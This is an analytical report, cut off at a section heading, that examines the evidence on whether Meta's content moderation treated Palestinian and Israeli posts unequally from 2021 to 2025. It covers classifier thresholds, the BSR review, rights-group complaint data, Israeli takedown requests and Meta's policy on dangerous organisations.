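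BSR left the figures out because the data did not meet its standards for formal publication. The Intercept's *Facebook Report Concludes Company Censorship Violated Palestinian Human Rights* nevertheless reported that Meta had deleted Arabic posts about the violence at "a far greater rate" than Hebrew ones. BSR gave no deletion rates. It compared wrongful removals per user and proactive detection, neither of which is the share of posts that Meta deleted.

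The review may also have been narrower than the Board requested. The Board asked for an examination of posts from users both inside and outside the region, but the moderation cases BSR describes analysing came from Israel and Palestine, so the Egyptian user's post would not have been among them. BSR also says that readers should not treat its report as an audit.

### Why the errors differed

The simplest cause is that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Suppose Greens and Blues each write 100,000 posts in their own languages, and 2% of each group's posts break the rule. The platform has a classifier only for the Greens' language. It catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts, and the platform removes everything flagged. For the Blues, the platform relies on user reports and removes 30% of violations and 0.1% of permitted posts.

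| | Greens (classifier) | Blues (user reports only) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts removed | 980 | 98 |
| Violations left up | 400 | 1,400 |

This is the pattern BSR described, and it arises here even though the two sides behave the same way and the classifier isn't prejudiced. The obvious remedy, a classifier for the Blues' language, would catch more of their threats but would probably also remove more of their harmless posts.

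Staff shortages made the Hebrew gap worse. In the weeks before the fighting, Meta had lost both employees and outsourced moderators who spoke Hebrew. On peak days, cases then rose to as much as ten times the usual number, and employees told BSR there were too few reviewers for either Arabic or Hebrew.

BSR was less certain about errors specific to Palestinian Arabic. It listed a higher classifier error rate among possible causes for Meta to investigate, but elsewhere called lower accuracy in this dialect likely because the dialect is less common and the classifiers learn from human reviewers' decisions. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, and a classifier trained on their mistakes would repeat them. Hebrew reviewers were more likely to know both the language and the local context, because most Hebrew speakers live in Israel.

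This explanation is plausible, but BSR published no test of it. Zaghouani and colleagues' later results suggest that the dialect is not inherently too hard for a classifier, though they are weak evidence about the classifiers Meta was using in 2021.

Some of the difference came from Meta's rules. The dangerous organisations policy draws on US lists of terrorist groups, and BSR found that such lists focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim. Palestinians were also more likely to break the policy because Hamas, a listed group, governed Gaza.

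### How Meta blocked #AlAqsa

In the most conspicuous error of that month, which did not involve a classifier, Instagram hid #AlAqsa from search results. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa mosque, where Israeli police and Palestinians had been clashing. A worker in Meta's outsourced operations had added it to a list of blocked hashtags while using an updated US Treasury Department list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed Palestinian group.

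BuzzFeed News, which obtained employees' internal messages, reported that Instagram had also removed some posts, including an infographic about events at the mosque. A reviewer or system had linked the infographic to a "designated organization" because it mentioned "alaqsa". An employee on Meta's dangerous organisations team wrote that sharing a name with a listed group did not break the rules and that such removals were errors.

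The company blamed human error and denied that a government had requested the restriction. Ashraf Zeitoon, who led Facebook's policy work in the Middle East and North Africa until 2017, doubted this. He argued that the company's terrorism experts could easily tell the mosque from the militia, and suggested that fear of upsetting Israeli interests may have played a part. BSR's account fits the company's explanation better, because it identifies the list the worker used and a lack of oversight that let the mistake through, but BSR got this information from people at Meta.

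An error of this kind was more likely to affect Muslims than others, because when most of the names on a list come from Muslim organisations, careless keyword matching will mostly catch words that matter to Muslims. By September 2022, Meta required its specialist teams to approve new keywords. Sissons (2022), the company's director of human rights, wrote in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact in Israel* that the error "never should have happened". A year later, Meta (2023) said it knew of no comparable errors since introducing this requirement.

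### False strikes and shrinking audiences

A wrongful removal could affect users long after the post had stopped mattering, because Meta also added strikes to their accounts. As strikes accumulated, Meta could show their posts to fewer people or make their accounts harder to find. Palestinians were more likely to be affected by the dangerous organisations policy, which carried heavier penalties than the rules on hate speech or incitement, so mistakes tended to harm them more.

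Strikes stayed on the accounts of people who had not appealed, even if their posts had broken no rule. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to find, but not when it reduced the visibility of their posts. Journalists and activists could therefore lose much of their audience during the fighting without knowing why.

Strikes were only one possible reason for a smaller audience. On 5 and 6 May, a technical fault stopped Instagram users around the world from posting stories that reshared other posts. Meta also temporarily reduced the visibility of posts that people in Israel and Palestine had repeatedly reshared, whatever their content. The reduction would have affected one side more if that side relied more on resharing to spread news, but BSR gave no figures to show whether this happened.

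### Intentional and unintentional bias

The Oversight Board had asked about bias without defining it. BSR distinguished intentional bias, where someone deliberately treats people differently, from unintentional bias, where a policy or process looks neutral or exists for legal reasons but affects people differently.

BSR identified "various instances of unintentional bias" affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, and concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' rights to free expression, assembly, political participation and non-discrimination. It did not identify intentional bias, either in Meta as a whole or among individual employees, and found no evidence of racial, ethnic, national or religious hostility in the teams that governed moderation.

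The finding on intent deserves some caution because it rests on interviews and on data that Meta shared, and people rarely admit prejudice to a consultant their employer hired. But the causes BSR identified could produce much of the asymmetry without anyone intending it, and no obvious part of it required hostility as an explanation.

Sissons described the finding on intentional bias much as BSR did. But she wrote that Meta's policies and processes sometimes had an "unintentional impact" on Palestinian and Arab communities, which is milder than BSR's "unintentional bias". A footnote in Meta's formal response said that publishing the response did not mean the company accepted BSR's methods or any of its findings, and Meta repeated this disclaimer in each later update.

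More than 70 organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, welcomed BSR's report in a joint statement but disputed its description of the bias as "unintentional". They had complained to Meta about its treatment of Palestinians for years, and argued that the bias became intentional once the company knew about it and failed to fix it. The disagreement is partly about the word, since BSR was asking whether anyone meant to treat Palestinians worse and the groups were asking whether Meta knew that it did. Someone can accept BSR's finding and still hold Meta more responsible because it had been told about the problem repeatedly.

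The groups also argued that BSR had underestimated the Israeli government's role. They said Israel's Cyber Unit sent Meta tens of thousands of voluntary takedown requests a year, and that Meta had historically complied with about 90% of them. If those figures are right, the requests could have had a considerable effect on enforcement. But the figures don't show how many of the posts were harmless. The Board had already failed to get details from Facebook about Israeli requests during the conflict.

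Criticism also came from the other direction. NGO Monitor's *The Influence of Political Advocacy NGOs on Meta’s Human Rights Content Moderation* alleges that the process lacked impartiality and had potential conflicts of interest, and objects to the involvement of groups with a history of campaigning against Israel. Partisan interviewees could have influenced BSR's account of how users experienced moderation, but they are less likely to have affected its main comparisons, which relied on Meta's data, documents and staff.

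### What became of the 21 recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta initially committed to implementing ten and partly implementing four, and said it would assess the feasibility of six. It declined one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. The table shows their progress through Meta's first update, Meta (2024) and the final update, Meta (2025). Meta said four measures were already in place by September 2022, so the table counts them as implemented throughout.

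| Update | Implemented | In progress | No further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| September 2024 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

The final update describes all 16 as "fully implemented", although Meta's definition of "complete" includes partial implementation of its commitments. For example, BSR recommended that Meta consult others and prepare a public statement of how it understood its legal obligations on terrorist groups. Meta marked this complete after consultations and briefings, but did not point to a dedicated statement.

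Some of Meta's changes were substantial. By September 2022 it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, which addressed the clearest technical difference between its Arabic and Hebrew moderation. 7amleh (2023) welcomed the classifier. Meta also rewrote parts of the dangerous organisations policy, and in November 2024 it began directing Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect.

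Meta warned in 2022 that it was harder to keep classifiers accurate in less widely spoken languages because training takes so much data. In September 2023 it marked the recommendation complete. Shtaya (2023) reports in *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* that, soon after Hamas attacked Israel that October, Meta acknowledged internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data. Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz (2023) also reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that some of Meta's tools had too little Hebrew data to work effectively.

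A year later, 12 organisations asked Meta to publish the classifier's accuracy, precision and recall, in a letter reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024). Without these figures for both languages, outsiders cannot tell how much the new classifier reduced the asymmetry.

Meta made less progress on the recommendations that would have helped people measure uneven enforcement. BSR had asked the company to assess how accurately it enforced the dangerous organisations policy in Arabic, and to monitor over-enforcement and under-enforcement during crises. Meta replied that it already did both and counted them as implemented, but it gave no results in its updates. The one recommendation still in progress is to disclose how many posts governments report for breaking Meta's own rules. Meta promised country-level figures on these requests in 2021, and four years later it was still working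 on systems to collect them.

Meta is taking no further action on four recommendations. Two of these, on the research funding and the publication of moderators' internal guidance, had been settled by 2023. In 2025 the company also dropped plans to give users more specific reasons for strikes, citing higher priorities. It dropped plans to track how much hate speech targets particular groups as well. Meta had earlier said that such tracking was difficult and carried a risk of profiling, but by 2025 it cited limited resources and the need to prioritise wider policy changes.

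In *Meta's Yet Another PR Stunt*, Linis-Dinco rejects that explanation, pointing to the $14.3 billion Meta invested in the data-labelling company Scale AI. Linis-Dinco argues that choosing not to measure targeted hostility protects Meta from having to show who is harmed. The decision affects both sides of the conflict, because Meta still has no planned way to report whether antisemitic or anti-Palestinian hate is rising on its platforms, or which of the two it misses more often.

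## What has been documented about Palestinian and Israeli content since October 2023, and how strong is the evidence?

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 200 hostage. In the war that followed, Israeli forces had killed about 18,700 people in Gaza by mid-December, according to the authorities there. Journalists, campaigners and academics have since gathered much more evidence about Meta's moderation of the conflict than they had in 2021, but nobody has published error rates for both sides' content. The most direct evidence concerns a classifier setting.

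### A stricter threshold for the Palestinian territories

Instagram hides comments when a classifier's confidence that they are hostile reaches a set threshold. *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a summary by the Israeli outlet Ynetnews of the *Wall Street Journal* investigation by Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz, reports that comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose to between five and ten times their earlier level after the October 2023 attack. Meta then lowered the threshold from 80% to 40%, according to the summary. The company was satisfied with the results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so it lowered the threshold there to 25%.

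The fall from 80% to 25% was the change for Palestinians over time. The gap between Meta's treatment of Palestinians and its treatment of their neighbours was smaller, because the neighbours were at 40%.

The percentages all come from the *Journal*'s reporting, but the measure has better support. The opening of *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* describes a second tightening of Meta's filters that applied only in the Palestinian territories. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, published in December 2024, drew on leaked documents about tougher moderation of Palestinians' Instagram comments, including an engineer's warning that it might introduce "a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the measure to the BBC and said it was needed to respond to a spike in hateful content. Meta also said it had since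 reversed the policy changes made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

If a classifier accurately estimates the probability that a comment is hostile, a comment that scores 30% is probably harmless. Most of the additional comments hidden by lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% are therefore harmless. Suppose people in one territory write 100,000 comments. The classifier scores 2,000 of them above 80%, with an average of 90%; 3,000 between 40% and 80%, with an average of 60%; and 3,000 between 25% and 40%, with an average of 32%. The rest average 2%.

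| Threshold | Comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | False positive rate | Hostile comments left visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 4,600 |
| 40% | 5,000 | 1,400 | 1.5% | 2,800 |
| 25% | 8,000 | 3,440 | 3.7% | 1,840 |

In this example, the last step hides 960 more hostile comments and 2,040 more harmless ones. The real proportions depend on the distribution of Instagram's scores, which Meta has not published.

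Meta told the *Journal* that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to match its results in other regions. This makes sense if the aim was to leave readers everywhere with similar amounts of abuse. But where more comments are hostile, Meta can meet that aim only by hiding a larger share of them, and the lower threshold hides more harmless comments too. A Palestinian's innocuous comment became more likely to be hidden because other people in the same place had written hateful ones.

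A lower threshold could also be fair if the classifier's scores for Palestinian Arabic were too low, as in the earlier example of three languages. The *Journal* reported that Meta's tools performed poorly on the dialect, but poor performance can produce scores that are too high as well as too low, and Meta said it lowered the threshold because of the number of violations. Unless the scores were too low, Meta was knowingly accepting a higher false positive rate for Palestinians.

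The 40% threshold in Israel may have had little effect on Hebrew comments, since Meta was not using its new Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments in October 2023.

### Other emergency measures

Meta lowered other thresholds too, and accounts of the war often conflate them. On 13 October it announced that it would lower the threshold for excluding suspect posts from recommendations. Those posts stay online, but fewer strangers see them. Meta also lowered the threshold at which its classifiers remove posts altogether.

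That last change harmed Israelis as well. One Oversight Board case concerned a Facebook video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. The person who posted it wanted people to understand the horror of 7 October, but Meta's automated systems flagged it. According to Today in the Markets' *Meta faces accusations over content moderation in Israel-Hamas conflict*, the Board concluded that the lower thresholds had reduced the risk from harmful content but made Meta more likely to remove valuable posts by mistake.

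Meta also built banks of known videos and automatically removed anything that matched. It withheld the usual strikes for these removals, which limited the damage to people who had posted a video to condemn it. According to a Board decision in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, Meta had not restored its earlier thresholds as of 11 December 2023.

### More than a thousand complaints

For *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), Human Rights Watch asked the public in English, Arabic and Hebrew for examples of online censorship of any viewpoint on the conflict. It reviewed 1,285 reports that arrived by 28 November and kept 1,050 cases, leaving out those with too little evidence and those it could not confirm involved peaceful content. The suppressed content supported Palestinians in 1,049 cases and Israel in one.

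Human Rights Watch cautions that this split may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship. If one in five wrongly restricted supporters of the Palestinians wrote in, but only one in 500 wrongly restricted supporters of Israel did, a true ratio of ten to one would produce much the same split. Response rates could easily differ this much because Human Rights Watch accuses Israeli authorities of apartheid, and many of Israel's supporters regard it as hostile.

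The screening makes the individual cases more persuasive than raw complaints. In one case, Instagram removed a picture of a fully clothed dead man holding a dead girl for breaking its rule on nudity or sexual activity. More than 300 people provided evidence that they could not appeal because the appeal system had malfunctioned. Meta told the researchers that its temporary measures could inadvertently limit harmless or even helpful content, and that people outside the EU could not appeal when it demoted a post.

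The cases came from more than 60 countries and most were in English, so poor handling of Palestinian Arabic, which BSR had considered a likely cause of errors in 2021, cannot explain most of them. Meta's rules may account for some, since the dangerous organisations policy restricts support for Hamas in any language. Spam filters may explain others. Dozens of people had trouble reposting or commenting on the organisation's call for evidence, which Meta's systems had flagged as spam. A filter that reacts to many people posting the same thing would affect any large campaign, whatever its politics.

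### Ten judges for each deleted post

*Who Should Set the Standards?* gets closer to measuring whether removals were right. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen asked Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted and received 448, most of them about the conflict. Ten other Arabs then judged each post. They judged that the post broke none of Facebook's rules about 60% of the time, and that it should have stayed up 71% of the time.

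The paper appeared in 2025 but covers the conflict of May 2021, so it can't show what happened after October 2023. Users also chose which posts to submit, and presumably preferred those that made Facebook look unreasonable, so the 60% is a poor estimate of how often Facebook's deletions of Arabic posts were wrong in general. The study includes no Hebrew posts and no posts that Facebook left up, so it provides no evidence on whether Arabic speakers fared worse than anyone else.

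Still, the difference between the two percentages means that in at least 11% of judgments, the annotator accepted that the post broke a rule but would have kept it. Making Facebook's classifiers more accurate would not satisfy these annotators, because they object to the rule itself.

Some users had gotten around the software by writing Arabic without the dots that distinguish many of its letters. Readers could usually work out the words, but Facebook's systems had trouble recognizing them.

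### The 7amleh–Utrecht study and its denominators

The largest collection, which covers both conflicts, consists of 3,520 cases that Facebook and Instagram users submitted to the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh. Cristiano (2026), of Utrecht University, analysed them in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*, which 7amleh published. "Platformicide" refers to what the study calls the structural and intentional erasure of Palestinians from social media.

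Cristiano acknowledges that the data only show what users reported, so they can't establish how likely Meta is to wrongly moderate Palestinian content compared with other content. The researchers also often could not see what had happened, because only 620 cases (17.6%) included a screenshot of both the post and Meta's action.

The rule at issue could be identified in 1,144 of the 3,520 cases (32.5%), sometimes because Meta had named it and sometimes by inference. The dangerous organisations policy was the most common known reason, with 654 cases, which is 57.2% of those with a known rule but only 18.6% of the total. Its share of the cases with a known rule fell from 62.7% before 7 October 2023 to 48.4% afterwards.

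Several of the examples are hard to defend. Meta took down a journalist's post that quoted the leader of Hezbollah, with quotation marks and attribution, and later restored it. Another journalist cited a report in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* about the last moments of the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar and received a 90-day ban on live video. In both cases, the system or reviewer apparently failed to distinguish mentioning a listed group from supporting it. Meta also removed and then restored posts by the US Campaign for Palestinian Rights. It had removed them as spam, probably because they all linked to the group's petitions and protests. Those removals look more like the spam problem in the Human Rights Watch cases than a reaction to an opinion.

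After 7amleh took up users' cases, Meta reversed 926 decisions (one table has 927). That is 26.3% of all the cases and about a third of the 2,828 that 7amleh appealed. These reversals are the best evidence in the study, because a company has little reason to admit mistakes it did not make. Meta reversed a smaller share, 15.6%, of the cases under the dangerous organisations policy. Either those decisions were more often correct, or Meta is more reluctant to reverse decisions about terrorism.

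Cristiano also argues that Meta's moderation became less accurate during the war, because restorations rose from 17 cases to 330. Those 347 cases include only appeals that received a clear communication from Meta, and the study doesn't give dates for the other 580 or so restorations.

Their dates could change the result. If all 580 came before the war, the share of appeals that Meta restored fell slightly, from about 35% to 31%. A likelier guess is that they were spread over time like the appeals that got no communication, three-quarters of which were from before the war. The share restored would then have risen from about 26% to 44%, a substantial increase but much smaller than the one in the study's summary, from 2.2% to 44.2%.

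Meta also became more willing to answer. The next table uses the study's counts of how Meta responded to 7amleh's appeals.

| | Before 7 October 2023 | After 7 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 1,724 | 1,077 |
| No communication from Meta | 1,013 (58.8%) | 342 (31.8%) |
| Communications from Meta | 711 | 735 |
| Admitted wrongful removals or restrictions | 17 | 297 |
| Admissions as a share of communications | 2.4% | 40.4% |

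The number of replies barely changed, so it cannot explain the rise in admissions of error. Meta may have made more errors, or it may have become more open about them. The 17 admissions from before the war match the 17 restorations that came with a clear communication, and most of the undated restorations probably belong to the same period. Meta seems to have often corrected mistakes without saying so, and later started to label them as mistakes. If so, the rise in admissions partly reflects better communication, which 7amleh had been asking for.

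The researchers' own verdicts have a similar problem. Among the cases where Meta had communicated, they judged 20.6% unfair before the war and 51.5% after it. But they could not assess 73.6% of the earlier cases and 42.7% of the later ones. Among the cases they could assess, the unfair share rose from 78% to 90%.

Another figure appears to have the wrong denominator. Cristiano writes that, of 465 cases from media outlets under the dangerous organisations policy, only 20 contained sufficient grounds for applying it. The 465 figure covers all cases from media outlets, including those under other rules or no rule. The study identified the dangerous organisations policy in only 102 of them.

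Users also did not submit cases much faster during the war, averaging roughly 60 a month in both periods. An average can hide short surges, and 7amleh has found that complaints rise during unrest, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Some people may also have stopped reporting because they expected no result. Still, these averages are not evidence of a lasting increase in wrongful moderation.

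### An accuracy score for Arabic but not for Hebrew

A former Meta employee gave journalists internal guidance from spring 2024. According to The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024), Meta had human experts recheck moderation decisions in languages including English, Spanish, Arabic and Thai to produce an accuracy score, called "policy precision" internally. For some Hebrew decisions, the documents called such scoring "unfeasible" because of an "absence of translation". The former employee said that Meta lacked reviewers who knew Hebrew and checked it only ad hoc. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including Hebrew-speaking reviewers.

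The former employee's conclusion that this difference could lead to over-enforcement in Arabic doesn't follow. Checking Arabic decisions more systematically should help Meta find and correct wrongful removals in Arabic, while mistakes in Hebrew would more often go unnoticed. The missing score matters mostly because Meta could not properly compare the two languages without it. Even with both scores, Meta would not have known how many threats it missed, and missed threats were the main problem BSR had found in Hebrew.

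The documents also cover the banks of images that Meta's systems match against new posts. The former employee said that colleagues had noticed harmless images in a bank created after 7 October, and the documents state that Meta then had no process for removing certain material it had later decided was permissible. Meta said removing an item was relatively easy. Such an error does unusual damage because the system repeats it every time somebody posts the image, and it could affect Palestinian or Israeli content, depending on the image.

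Under the same guidance, moderators had to remove calls to boycott Jewish or Muslim shops but allow calls to boycott Israeli or Arab ones. Meta said that boycotts based on nationality are usually political protest. Nadim Nashif, the director of 7amleh, objected that "Arab" covers people from many countries while "Israeli" refers to one state.

### Audiences for Palestinian and Israeli news

The BBC is the only one of these sources to compare the two sides with the same public measure. Its journalists added up engagement (comments, reactions and shares) on the Facebook pages of prominent news organisations in the year before and the year after 7 October 2023.

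| Pages | Number | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian news organisations | 20 | Down 77% |
| Israeli news organisations | 20 | Up almost 37% |
| Arabic-language news organisations elsewhere | 30 | Up nearly 100% |

The third group makes this study much stronger than a simple comparison of Palestinian and Israeli pages. Pages in that group publish in Arabic, so a general weakness in handling the language should have limited their engagement too. If engagement with the Palestinian pages had grown at the same rate as engagement with the third group, it would have been almost nine times higher than it was.

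Other factors could still have reduced engagement. Repeated blackouts cut people in Gaza off from the internet, and the war killed many journalists there and forced others to flee. That would hurt pages with a large local audience or staff in Gaza more than it would hurt Al Jazeera. But several of the main outlets operate from the West Bank, and a 77% fall is very large for organisations covering the biggest news story in the region. Palestine TV, which has 5.8 million followers, also gave the BBC figures showing a 60% drop in the number of people seeing its posts, which a lack of interest among readers would not obviously explain.

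Meta's response makes it more likely that its systems played some role in the fall in Palestinian outlets' engagement. It pointed to its temporary measures of October 2023 and said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement. Palestinian outlets had little else to report, so a rule that reduced the reach of war coverage regardless of viewpoint could have hurt their engagement far more than that of Israeli or Gulf media. Meta called any suggestion that it deliberately suppressed a voice "unequivocally false". The BBC's data can't show whether any suppression was deliberate, or how much of the fall came from classifiers.

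### Requests from the Israeli government

Some removals start with government requests rather than a classifier. Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, sends platforms lists of posts that it says break the law or the platforms' own rules. Human Rights Watch cites official figures showing that the unit made 5,990 requests in 2021, about 90% of them to Facebook and Instagram, and that platforms overall complied with 82%. Meta's transparency figures for that year record only 291 restrictions in Israel under local law, because they exclude posts that Meta removed for breaking its own rules.

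In the first five weeks of the 2023 war, the prosecutor's office sent 9,500 requests, nearly 60% of them to Meta. Media reports put the compliance rate across platforms at 94%.

Drop Site News' *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts* reported in 2025 that Meta had complied with 94% of Israel's takedown requests since 7 October, removing more than 90,000 posts in an average of 30 seconds. The data came from whistleblowers, and the outlet says several people inside Meta confirmed it. Only 1.3% of the requests targeted users in Israel, while 21.1% targeted Egyptians, 16.6% Jordanians and 15.6% Palestinians. By comparison, 95% of Brazil's requests concerned content from Brazil.

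If Israel reported only obvious praise of the 7 October attack, Meta should have granted nearly all its requests, and 95% of them fell under terrorism or violence and incitement. The process still looks careless. According to the leak, every request used the same text regardless of what the posts contained, and each linked to 15 posts on average. The whistleblowers also said that Meta removed the posts without human review, although people usually check reports from governments. Nobody has published a sample of the 90,000 posts for others to judge.

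Drop Site News also reports that Meta removed or suppressed a further 38.8 million posts through expanded automation, roughly 400 times the leaked figure for posts removed on request. It presents both figures as part of one Israeli campaign, but gives no evidence that Israel requested the 38.8 million. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report alleges Meta facilitated Israeli-led crackdown on pro-Palestinian content* goes further and attributes more than 30 million removed or suppressed posts to Meta's compliance.

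The requests could still affect posts that no official ever saw. The whistleblowers said that the outcomes fed back into the AI that Meta uses to judge similar content. If reviewers had not checked those removals, the model would be learning to treat the posts selected by the Israeli government as correct examples of violations. This would make the model itself asymmetric, but the whistleblowers are the only source for the claim that the outcomes fed back into it.

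Israel has continued to ask Meta to remove content. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) describes requests to remove posts that mourned Iran's supreme leader, supported Iranian attacks or showed where missiles had landed. In some requests, Israel cited only Meta's rules and did not claim that the post was illegal in Israel. Meta complied in some cases but, according to a source familiar with the matter, had declined to ban all images of war damage in Israel. Meta's spokesperson said that anyone can report content and that the company applies the same policies regardless of who reports it.

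Israel also has an advocate inside Meta, which few countries have. The Intercept's *Meta’s Israel Policy Chief Tried to Suppress Pro-Palestinian Instagram Posts* (2024) reported that Jordana Cutler, a former senior Israeli official, had repeatedly flagged posts by Students for Justice in Palestine, which helped lead protests on American campuses. Flagging a post doesn't guarantee Meta will remove it.

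Palestinians also have a channel, through 7amleh's membership of Meta's Trusted Partner programme, but it has worked much less well. Meta did not reply to 48% of 7amleh's appeals and restored content or accounts in about a third of them. These figures are only loosely comparable with Israel's 94%, because Israel was asking Meta to remove content while 7amleh was asking it to reverse moderation decisions, and the quality of the requests may differ. The Intercept and Drop Site News are strongly critical of Israel's conduct, and their language is often stronger than their documents support. But the Israeli authorities have themselves published similar compliance rates.

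### Hate that stayed online

7amleh and Human Rights Watch collected complaints about posts that Meta removed or made harder to see. Organisations that monitor hate speech instead collect posts that are still up. CyberWell, an Israeli non-profit, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, look for antisemitic posts and press platforms to remove them. 7amleh also uses its own language model to count violent and racist posts in Hebrew. Each organisation sets out to find hatred of the people it defends, so their totals cannot show which side suffers more of it.

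They also can't show how much a platform's classifier misses. Suppose users write 10,000 antisemitic posts. A good classifier removes 95% of them and leaves 500, while a poor one removes 20% and leaves 8,000. A monitoring group with time to find 200 posts could find 200 missed posts under either classifier. If the group reports them and the platform removes 60, the 30% removal rate measures how the platform handles reports, not how much the classifier caught beforehand.

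7amleh's method can search far more posts, but it adds the errors of a second classifier. If 0.5% of ten million Hebrew posts are violent and the classifier finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it will count 139,500 violent posts when there are 50,000.

The monitors' definitions are also contested. CyberWell and the Anti-Defamation League both support the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, whose examples include some claims about Israel. Many critics of Israel consider those claims legitimate political speech. One group could therefore record a post as missed hate speech, while another could record its removal as censorship.

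The evidence that Meta's tools were weak is stronger than the evidence of how much hatred they missed. The *Journal* and the *Guardian* both found, from internal sources, that Meta had trouble with Hebrew even after introducing a classifier meant to fix that problem. Nashif told *Columbia Journalism Review* that the company's changes were "not very effective" against anti-Arab hatred. Meta says it adopted the 25% threshold because hateful Arabic comments kept getting through at 40%. Ynetnews reports that Hamas supporters had been posting taunts about people who had been killed or kidnapped. The same filter could therefore let through too much Arabic abuse of Jewish and Israeli users and remove too many harmless comments by Palestinians.

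Meta's January 2025 changes may have increased abuse of both Palestinians and Jews. The company said it would focus enforcement on illegal content and severe violations, and it loosened its rules on insults in political and religious debate. Cristiano argues that Palestinians could be harmed in two ways, because terrorism rules stay strict while protection from hatred weakens. The point about weaker protection applies to Jews too, although six months earlier Meta had widened its protection against the use of "Zionist" as a substitute for "Jew". Nobody has yet measured the combined effect on either group.

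### Where unlike sources agree

Agreement between sources is the strongest evidence when they have different methods and interests. Human Rights Watch consulted 7amleh during its research, and Cristiano and Drop Site News both cite Human Rights Watch, so these sources are less independent than they may appear. Meta's statements and internal documents provide a better check on them.

By that standard, the stricter threshold for Palestinians is well established. Employees objected to it, two news organisations saw documents about it, and Meta confirmed it. Meta's difficulty in moderating Hebrew is also well established. BSR, the *Journal* and the *Guardian* all reported it based on information from the company's own staff or records, although Meta disputes the size of the gap in checking. Official Israeli figures and leaked Meta data both show the high rate of compliance with Israeli requests.

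There is also no serious doubt that peaceful posts about Palestinians were wrongly removed. Two organisations collected complaints about such removals, and Meta reversed hundreds of those decisions. Neither set of cases shows what share of Palestinian posts Meta wrongly removes, or how that compares with Israeli posts. The figures of 1,049 to one and 57.2%, and the 60% from the Arab annotators, all describe posts that users chose to send in.

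There is good but indirect evidence that Meta treats comparable Palestinian and Israeli speech differently. Meta set a lower threshold for hiding content in the Palestinian territories, and Palestinian news pages lost most of their engagement while Israeli and other Arabic news pages gained. However, the evidence does not include error rates for the threshold or show what caused the changes in engagement. The evidence of intent is weaker. Meta chose the 25% threshold deliberately and knew whom it would affect, but its stated purpose was to hide abuse, and no published document shows that it set out to silence an opinion.

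## Which political judgments are written into the rules before a model is trained?

A classifier that makes no errors can still remove more posts by Greens than by Blues, as in the example of the banned Green militia. No comparison of error rates would reveal this asymmetry, because it comes from the rule.

The rule also determines what counts as an error. Suppose 1,000 posts call a dead member of a listed militia a martyr, and 300 of them celebrate the militia's attacks. If the rule bans the word, a classifier that removes all 1,000 posts has a precision of 100%. If the company narrows the rule to ban only posts that celebrate attacks, the same classifier removing the same posts has a precision of 30%. Meta made a similar change in 2024.

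### Who is on the list

Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy has two tiers. The first covers terrorist, hate and criminal groups, including any that the US government lists as foreign terrorist organisations, global terrorists or drug kingpins. Users may not glorify, support or represent these groups, and Meta may also remove "unclear references", such as positive remarks that stop short of glorifying violence. The second tier, which restricts other users less, includes armed groups that fight soldiers but do not intentionally target civilians. Users may report on, neutrally discuss or condemn listed groups, but Meta removes posts by default if a user's intention is unclear.

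The rules contain several political judgments. Meta defines terrorist organisations as non-state actors, so a national army can't be one, regardless of how many civilians it kills. The US lists reflect American priorities, since the State Department may list a foreign terrorist organisation only if it threatens Americans or US national security. Removing ambiguous posts by default most affects the people who have the most reason to mention listed groups.

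Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* calls the company's process "agnostic to region or ideology". Meta lists some groups that the US does not, but it won't delist a group that remains on a US list, even if the group has given up violence. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, considers this link to US politics biased against Muslims and Arabic speakers. When The Intercept published a leaked copy of Meta's full list in 2021, experts said it reflected American anxieties and foreign policy values since 9/11.

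The list extends beyond the Middle East. Criminal organisations made up the largest share of the groups and people Meta designated in 2022, slightly ahead of terrorist ones, and Meta also bans praise of white nationalism as an ideology. But the number of entries is a poor measure of the burden on speech, because few people need to discuss a drug cartel every day, while anyone writing about politics in Gaza has to mention Hamas.

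In an internal memo obtained by The Intercept (2023), Meta admitted that its ban on praising listed groups "also removes social and political discourse". In December 2023 the company replaced "praise" with "glorification", which means justifying a group's violence, celebrating it as an achievement or wishing to join in. It added the ban on unclear references at the same time, so some posts no longer banned as praise could still break the rule.

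### "Shaheed"

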